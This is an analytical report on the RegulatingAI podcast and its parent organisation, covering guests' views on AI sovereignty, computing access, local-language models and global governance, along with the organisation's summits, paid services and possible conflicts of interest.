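For most of the interviews with Indian, other Asian and African guests, the public accounts are RegulatingAI's press releases and articles in The American Bazaar. The two are not independent. On March 6, 2026, RegulatingAI (2026) issued a release about a panel on copyright and global collaboration. On June 22, Mukherjee (2026) published much of the same text word for word in *AI governance, copyright, global collaboration*. The editor's note says the article draws on a podcast series and doesn't mention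 the release. A June article in The American Bazaar about former Tunisian prime minister Mehdi Jomaa also opens with the wording of the press release about him.

The articles add quotations that seem closer to the recordings. In the panel article, the lawyer Pravin Anand explains that a sketch made in the hall would have copyright at once, without registration, whereas the release only summarises the point. In the release, Bradford says companies "don't wake up thinking about how to move democracy forward", while the article has a longer, looser answer in different words. Somebody appears to have tidied up what she said and kept the quotation marks, so the quotations in these releases are best read as paraphrases.

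### Computing power and money

Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, talked to Puri in January 2026 about "sovereignty", which in this debate means a country's control over the AI it depends on. According to The American Bazaar, she fears a future in which countries must choose between an American and a Chinese digital life, and she wants them to build enough of their own industry to avoid that choice without isolating themselves. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, likewise argues that no country can separate entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI relies on.

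The guests from the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have to decide how much of this their countries can afford. India is trying to do a lot of it. Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission, told Puri in January 2026 that the state is giving start-ups and other developers cheap access to computing power so that they don't each have to solve the problem alone. It is also paying for Indian models, hosted in the country, for strategic and sensitive uses. Singh wants to add a layer of AI agents on top of these that "will be like a UPI for AI", according to The American Bazaar.

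UPI is India's public payment system, which lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another. The comparison with computing is attractive but imperfect, because an extra payment costs almost nothing, while every question to an AI model uses time on an expensive chip. Digital Watch's *Driving India's AI Future Growth Innovation and Impact* reports one speaker's estimate that India has 40,000 to 50,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs and needs 200,000.

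Nick Bradshaw, founder of the South African AI Association, doesn't expect Africa to follow India's route. He told Puri in October 2025 that the continent has about as many specialist AI companies as California. When Puri asked how Africa could compete without huge data centres, Bradshaw answered that "the number one path is collaboration", as Mukherjee reports. He meant the cloud programmes of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and regional projects such as the "AI factories" planned by the African company Cassava.

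Yet in RegulatingAI's *Africa's AI Awakening* (2025), Bradshaw also warns against Africa becoming a "data colony". He would resolve the tension by having Africans own the data and the models, even if they never make the chips. That may work while the cloud companies' terms are good, but Singh worries about trust between governments breaking down, which would still leave a country exposed if it owns a model but rents the machines.

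Armenia, with three million people, takes a third approach by trying to attract AI hardware. Its finance minister told Puri in November 2025 why Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is building a large facility there. In his notes, Puri credits abundant energy and engineering talent left from the Soviet era.

Brian Poe, a first-term congressman behind the Philippines' AI framework bill, spoke to Puri at Davos in January 2026. He is also trying to attract foreign investors. His bill would classify AI systems by risk, as the EU does, but add a regulatory sandbox and investment incentives. He described the future authority "more as a growth promotion agency rather than a regulatory agency", according to The American Bazaar.

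That should worry anyone who takes Puri's comparison with aviation seriously. The FAA once had to promote air travel as well as keep it safe, but Congress removed the duty to promote it in 1996, after a fatal crash raised doubts about combining the two. Poe would also give workers over 45 priority for retraining, which is sensible in a country whose call centres and back offices are vulnerable to AI. He stressed this side of his programme at home. Manila Bulletin's *People-first AI strategy a must, Brian Poe tells AI summit* (2026), published the same month, reports that he called for protection for workers and help for small businesses.

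Oby Ezekwesili, a former vice president of the World Bank who founded Human Capital Africa, challenged all these plans most sharply. In April 2026 she told Puri that economies can grow while families stay poor for generations, and that AI may repeat the pattern. Many Africans farm or sell goods on the street, and AI tools rarely meet their needs. According to RegulatingAI's release (2026), which mistakenly calls her "he", she would start with education and infrastructure. Her fellow guest Anja Manuel, of the Aspen Security Forum, was more hopeful and cited India's digital identity system, which has helped people get access to financial services, but she agreed that such benefits are not automatic.

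If Ezekwesili is right, a government with little money should probably spend it on schools and electricity before it builds a national model.

### Local languages

Puri's guests share his concern about English-language training data more widely than any of his other concerns. Bradford told him that about 70% of the data behind AI is in English. Most counts of web pages find a lower share, but Bradford is right about the imbalance. Bradshaw said that many of Africa's more than 2,000 languages lack even basic software support, and praised Masakhane, a project that builds language tools for them. Poe wants models that reflect the Philippines' languages and culture.

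Singh explained most clearly what such models are for. He said nearly 500 million Indians remain outside the digital economy because of barriers such as literacy, connectivity and the cost of a smartphone. A government service that people can use by speaking their own language would remove the literacy barrier, though they would still need a phone and a connection. India's Bhashini programme is building the speech and translation tools for such a service. South Asian Herald quotes Singh as saying that without models trained on Indian languages and social contexts, AI "will always remain misaligned with the people it is meant to serve".

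The guests differ over whether every country needs its own model. Maya Sherman, an innovation attaché at the Israeli embassy in India, thinks countries should invest in their own, as RegulatingAI (2026) reported in March. Bradford is less concerned because machine translation keeps improving. Translation is far cheaper than building a model, and it may be enough for filling in a form. It helps less with advice on law, farming or family life, where an answer drawn from American sources can be wrong for India even if it is translated accurately.

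Sherman also described programmes that taught Indian farmers to use AI for crop monitoring, weather forecasts and chatbot advice in several languages. This runs against Ezekwesili's view that the tools bypass such people, although training programmes show only that farmers can use them. Nobody on the show gave figures for harvests or incomes. In 2025, Shikoh Gitau, who heads the Kenyan technology company Qhala, made the strongest case for trying the tools. In an interview reported by The American Bazaar, she told Puri that people elsewhere discuss AI as a "nice-to-have", but "for us, it's a matter of life and death".

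### A seat in rule-making

In March 2026, Jomaa, an engineer who once worked in aerospace, repeated Puri's comparison of AI to aviation. He said aircraft makers have always innovated under strict safety rules, and AI developers could do the same with audits and continuous testing. He wants shared global principles because a system built in one country quickly spreads to others, and he wants Africa to help write them. RegulatingAI (2026) reports that the continent has roughly 18% of the world's people but only a small fraction of its data infrastructure. The release does not mention that Jomaa had joined RegulatingAI's advisory board in January, six weeks before his episode appeared.

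Mark Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at Oxford, went further in October 2025 and proposed an international AI agency under the United Nations. He drew on his years at ITER, the fusion project in France that China, Russia, the United States and others are building together. ITER shows that rivals can share a difficult technical programme, but it is many years behind schedule, which suggests that an international agency could struggle to keep up with AI.

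Bouverot thinks universal agreement is unrealistic. She prefers voluntary coalitions like those launched at the Paris summit she organised in February 2025, and she wants agreement on how to measure AI systems before anyone writes rigid rules. But the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, and a coalition without the United States, home to most of the leading developers, can do little to restrain them. Bradford also favours a "coalition of the willing", with India and the EU in prominent roles. That would give India a seat but would not guarantee one for Tunisia or Kenya.

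The guests also disagree about what countries should do in the meantime. Sherman praised India's mix of advisory guidelines and a data protection law as "smart experimentation", because it lets the government see how other countries' rules work. Bradford told Puri that innovation shouldn't run ahead of governance, and she wants India to combine European protection of rights with American-style capital markets. In Data2X's *Rethinking AI, Why Africa is Poised to Lead the Next Wave*, Gitau discusses how to write rules that enable African AI. Waiting carries little risk if the harms are small and reversible, but it is riskier with the deepfakes and job losses in informal work that Sherman herself listed.

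The Philippines has chosen to legislate, and Poe's risk tiers seem to have support there. UP CIDS (2026), a research centre at the University of the Philippines, held a forum in May for legislators, academics, advocates and industry experts, which 138 people attended in person or online. It found that participants broadly agreed with a House bill's provisions for risk tiers, graduated penalties and a right to an explanation. The audience chose to come, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

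Including a government in discussions about AI does not necessarily mean including the people it governs. BehanBox's *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* (2026) is an interview with two researchers at the non-profit IT for Change. In the introduction, the interviewer complains that everyone at the New Delhi summit, where Puri recorded several of his episodes, talked about equitable AI, but that evidence, specifics and the communities themselves were missing.

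## Summits, partnerships and paid services around the podcast, 2024 to 2026

At the New Delhi summit Puri was a panellist and exhibitor as well as an interviewer. By then his organisation had been appearing at conferences for well over a year, usually with a press release for each. These releases use words like "hosted", "partnered" and "collaborated" so loosely that the organisation's role has to be worked out case by case.

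RegulatingAI's most useful ally is Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers of democratic countries. In a notice announcing the partnership, the club promised to help its members join RegulatingAI's new advisory board and to work with the organisation on events. This is probably how a former president of Bolivia and a former prime minister of Finland came to sit on the board in 2024. That September, RegulatingAI announced that Puri would attend several meetings around the UN General Assembly, including the club's annual dinner, as the club's strategic partner.

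### London, Stargate, Geneva and Las Vegas

In November 2024 Puri spoke at the Financial Times' Future of AI Summit in London. RegulatingAI claimed to have "collaborated" with the summit, but it described contributing only to one panel and one session on data, and it reported no agreement with the organisers. On the panel, Puri and Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, discussed technology monopolies, privacy and how to make AI accessible to businesses of every size. Ambica Rajagopal, Michelin's chief data and AI officer, spoke in the data session. Zhang and Rajagopal were both RegulatingAI experts.

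Less than three months after that panel, Puri praised Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres. President Trump announced the venture in January 2025. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion, and to create more than 100,000 American jobs. In RegulatingAI's statement, Puri called the project "a pivotal moment for U.S. leadership in AI technology". He also said that RegulatingAI would work with the administration and industry to give start-ups and small firms access to heavy computing, which they usually can't afford.

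This is in tension with his warning, months earlier, that a few large companies would come to control AI. Stargate was meant to build capacity for OpenAI, which already had the most popular chatbot, and Puri mentioned no promise to share that capacity with competitors.

There is a reasonable case that the two positions are consistent. Lack of computing power is one of the main things that keep small companies out of AI, and when it is scarce the biggest customers tend to get it first. A large increase in supply should lower the price for everyone, including start-ups that don't use Stargate, because OpenAI would compete less for capacity elsewhere. The project also brought business to Oracle, a much smaller cloud provider than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In 2024 Puri had worried that regulation would entrench the large firms, but a building programme creates no legal barriers.

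That works for a small company that builds products on other companies' models. It helps much less if the company wants to train a rival to OpenAI's models, because it would be competing against hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure. Puri could have asked for a condition, such as reserving part of the capacity for small firms at a low price. India's government offers start-ups cheap computing in roughly this way.

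In July 2025 Puri had a more visible role at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Knowledge Networks (2025) described itself as a partner and recorded a podcast series there, with guests including Salesforce's head of government affairs, the chief executive of *The Atlantic* and the head of innovation at the UN refugee agency. Puri was master of ceremonies on the last day, which covered living robots, ecosystem restoration and food security. He also moderated a panel on global health with Peter Sands of the Global Fund and Sania Nishtar of the vaccine alliance Gavi. The press release includes praise for the podcast series from an ITU official, but no decisions or recommendations from these sessions.

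The organisation came closer to running an event in Las Vegas that August. RegulatingAI (2025) announced a partnership with Ai4 to launch a two-day policy summit at Ai4's industry conference. The announced speakers included Nicholas Dirks of the New York Academy of Sciences, Beth Linker of the security company Finite State, and Daniel Donovan, whom RegulatingAI calls a congressman although he left the House in January 2019. They were to discuss who is responsible when AI fails, whether regulation can keep up and how to protect jobs. RegulatingAI promised a chance to agree on "actionable strategies", but the announcement was made a week before the summit and doesn't show whether that happened.

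### New York and the five pillars of Doha

Puri's organisation's best claim to be a convener rests on the events it held with Club de Madrid. The two co-hosted a roundtable in New York on September 23, 2025, during the UN General Assembly (Club de Madrid, 2025). RegulatingAI (2025) named Danilo Türk of Slovenia, Stefan Löfven of Sweden and Leonel Fernández of the Dominican Republic among the former leaders present. The roundtable ended with a call for urgent, rights-based rules on AI, to which former leaders can lend some prestige, though they no longer have the power to carry it out.

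Two weeks later Puri and Jomaa were speakers at a side event on AI and vulnerable groups, according to the programme in Global Democracy Coalition's *Side Event at the OGP Global Summit* (2025). (OGP is the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups.)

In November 2025, Knowledge Networks co-organised a side event at the UN's Second World Summit for Social Development in Doha, though it claimed "a leading role" at the summit (Knowledge Networks, 2025). Club de Madrid's *Second World Summit for Social Development 2025* (2025) lists the other organisers as the club, the government of Kenya and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The club expected the session to produce recommendations for ethical and inclusive AI governance. The examples discussed included India's national AI programme and Kenyan climate tools based on M-Pesa, a mobile payment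 service.

At the event, Puri set out five "foundational pillars" for governing AI. The press release lists them without defining them, but their usual meanings are fairly clear.

The first is localised AI strategies, in which a country plans around its own languages, needs and infrastructure instead of copying the United States or the European Union. The second is risk-based regulation, the approach of the EU AI Act. A chatbot that gives a welfare office's opening hours would need little oversight, while software that decides who receives a benefit would need a lot. The third is strong data governance, which covers who may collect and use data and how accurate it has to be. Accuracy matters in welfare because a wrong record can make a family lose its income. The fourth is participatory frameworks, which give the people affected a say in how a government uses AI. The fifth is international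 cooperation, in which countries can share standards, expertise and perhaps computing power.

Few people would object to any of these, and Puri gave no order of priority for a government that can't afford all five. Risk-based regulation is the most interesting of the five, because he had been wary of the EU's version in his early essay. The first and last pillars can also conflict, because companies face a greater patchwork of rules as each country adapts its own to local conditions. Puri had called for a global framework to avoid such a patchwork.

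### Davos, New Delhi and the dialogue with Club de Madrid

In January 2026 Puri moderated a panel called "AI in a Regulated World" in Davos, during the World Economic Forum. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI hosted it, according to a release from Knowledge Networks (2026). The speakers were Johan Juhlin of Mavatar, a digital-health company, and Christopher Daden of Criteria Corp, which sells tests for job applicants.

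Puri summed up their view as "Clear rules don't slow innovation—they scale it." A company that knows what it has to prove can budget for it, and investors and customers can tell which products are safe to fund or buy. When requirements differ between countries, companies can exploit the gaps, which the panel called "accountability arbitrage". The speakers wanted shared principles across borders and specific rules for sectors such as hiring and health care, with independent validation and a way for people to appeal to a human.

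This is close to what Sioli and Platkin told Puri on the podcast, and it contradicts the premise of his usual question about stifling innovation. It is right that uncertainty makes companies hesitate even when the eventual rule is mild, but a clear rule can still be severe. The panel's slogan, "no audit, no deployment", is clear, and it would delay some products and keep others off the market. It is also closer to the drug approval system than anything Puri asked for in 2024 was. Companies in hiring and health care are used to proving that their products work, so an audit would probably cost them less than it would cost a newcomer, which is the sort of barrier Puri himself had warned about.

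Knowledge Networks took part and exhibited in the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Knowledge Networks (2026) announced beforehand that Puri would join a panel on trust in AI with Benifei, Vinesh Sukumar of the chipmaker Qualcomm and Daniel Dobos of the telecoms company Swisscom. The company, which was already trying to educate lawmakers and executives, also planned to use the summit to launch the ERAI Fellowship, an online programme that teaches journalists about AI, ethical reporting and governance.

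The next event with Club de Madrid took place online. Regulating AI dated it to May 12, 2026, and said it had produced six "action priorities". On June 18 it published a longer account, *RegualtingAI's Sanjay Puri and Club de Madrid Lead Global Call* (2026), which almost certainly describes the same session. The release misspells Regulating AI's name in its title and gives two different names for the keynote speaker, an ITU official.

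The speakers were more specific than those at most of these events. Tarja Halonen, a former president of Finland, preferred to work sector by sector, with companies and civil society involved. Esko Aho, a former Finnish prime minister, thought small countries could gain a lot by concentrating on uses in health care, education and public services. Ezekwesili proposed a global minimum set of rules, with national laws that can vary above it. This would partly reconcile Puri's pillars of local strategy and international cooperation, although governments would still have to agree on the minimum. Sean Cleary, a geopolitical strategist, wanted a clear purpose, enforceable norms and continuous oversight in place before anyone deploys an AI system.

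The organisers planned to submit the conclusions to the UN leadership before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. The conclusions had a more definite recipient than those of earlier sessions, but the UN was not obliged to act on them. Puri closed by saying the choice is between "governed innovation and ungoverned risk". The phrase leaves out badly governed innovation, which had been one of his main worries in 2024.

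### PolicyOra, the awards and the certification

Knowledge Networks launched PolicyOra on April 21, 2026, a website that collects new laws, regulatory filings and expert commentary on AI from around the world for compliance teams, executives, researchers and governments. Puri said in the announcement that the gap between changes in policy and organisations' response to them "is costing institutions dearly" (Knowledge Networks, 2026). Users can sign up free. There is presumably also a paid version, because a page recruiting PolicyOra's advisory board, apparently from before the launch, offers board members complimentary "enterprise-level access".

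The service meets a need, since few legal departments can follow AI law in dozens of countries, but its marketing is less convincing. On April 22, PolicyOra (2026) announced "new data" on the pressure facing legal teams, but the only figures it attributes to a source come from a survey of 975 executives by the consultancy EY. In that survey, 99% reported losses from AI-related risks, and 57% cited breaches of AI regulations. A tracker could help more with breaches of rules that companies didn't know about than with breaches of rules they knowingly ignored.

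The extent of PolicyOra's coverage is also unclear. The April 22 release gives it as more than 30 jurisdictions. Two days later, PolicyOra's *Legal Teams Are The New Architects of AI Governance* (2026) gave it as more than 50 countries and 500 regulations. On the recruiting page, Knowledge Networks already claimed Fortune 500 clients, without naming any. The same page lists Canada's proposed AI and Data Act among the main frameworks PolicyOra tracks, although the bill died in January 2025. Compliance teams need to know which bills have died, though a tracker may have good reason to keep records of them.

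Knowledge Networks still advertised PolicyOra as one of its projects in June 2026. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *PolicyOra.ai* (2026), lists it as active in late April but links only to the launch release. As of December 2026, there seem to be no public figures for its users or revenue.

The schedule for the Universal AI Awards changed before the first ceremony. An early plan in Knowledge Networks' *Universal AI Awards* (2026) placed the first ceremony in the Gulf in the second quarter, followed by one in Europe and a finale in Miami on December 14 and 15, alongside the G20 summit. By June, the Gulf was no longer on the schedule. Knowledge Networks (2026) now promised ceremonies in New Delhi on September 17, Amsterdam in October and Miami in December, with free nominations and an independent check on the judging.

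There seems to be no news report that the New Delhi ceremony took place. The organisation issues press releases about single panels, so it would normally have announced its first winners, though the ceremony may have been a small event that nobody covered. The Miami date is still to come.

The certification appears to have made less progress. On its planning page, Knowledge Networks described a credential in responsible AI leadership for senior executives, to launch in the second quarter of 2026. The course would cover risk management, ethical deployment, leadership strategy, legal compliance and how to assess AI's effects on society and the environment. Knowledge Networks claims UNESCO and ASEAN as partners and says that no globally recognised standard for such a credential exists, although the International Association of Privacy Professionals already certifies people in AI governance.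 Regulating AI still listed the project in early June, but a week later it was missing from Knowledge Networks' list of initiatives. No launch announcement seems to have followed, and the project has probably been delayed or dropped.

### Several roles in one organisation

Puri's organisation briefs congressional staff, interviews the lawmakers they work for, trains journalists and offers companies help with the resulting laws. It also has a speakers bureau, which Knowledge Networks markets to companies, governments and conference organisers. Partner firms get a share of the revenue.

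Much of this is publicly disclosed. The releases for PolicyOra and the awards name Knowledge Networks as the parent and list its other projects, and Sanjay Puri's *Media Kit* includes his roles at AutoNebula and USINPAC. The combination isn't unusual either. The Financial Times reports on technology companies and also sells conferences to them, and many nonprofits charge for training or events to fund work that brings in no money. A charity can legally do this, though it may owe tax on income from business unrelated to its mission.

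It isn't obvious whether Puri's commercial interests favor uniform AI rules. If Congress adopted a single national standard, PolicyOra would lose some of its appeal to American customers, who would no longer need a guide to fifty sets of rules. Yet Puri has argued for uniform rules since 2024, and almost any new AI law, including the clear and auditable kind he praised in Davos, gives companies a reason to buy compliance services.

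In the early plan for the awards, sponsorship cost from $25,000 to more than $500,000, and the top tier included seats on the jury and the advisory board. A top-tier sponsor could therefore have helped judge its competitors, or itself, unless the rules made it step aside. This may have changed, as the June announcement offers sponsorships but does not list what they include. The early plan also listed "policy influence" as a benefit for sponsors. This may just be careless sales copy, but it is an odd offer from Puri's organisation, since he says RegulatingAI only educates decision-makers.

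There is no evidence that a sponsor or customer has bought an interview, or that any lawmaker did a favour in return for one. But the launch materials don't name PolicyOra's paying customers or the awards' sponsors, so a listener can't tell whether a corporate guest is also a client. It is also unclear whether the charity owns these services. Knowledge Networks claims charitable status elsewhere, but the release for the New Delhi summit calls it "the company".

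Readers can check some of this in public records. Tax-exempt organisations must publish their annual returns, which show revenue from services and the pay of senior officers. Federal election records would show whether USINPAC has given money to members of Congress who appeared on the podcast. For the rest, Puri could tell listeners at the start of an episode when a guest's employer is a sponsor or customer.
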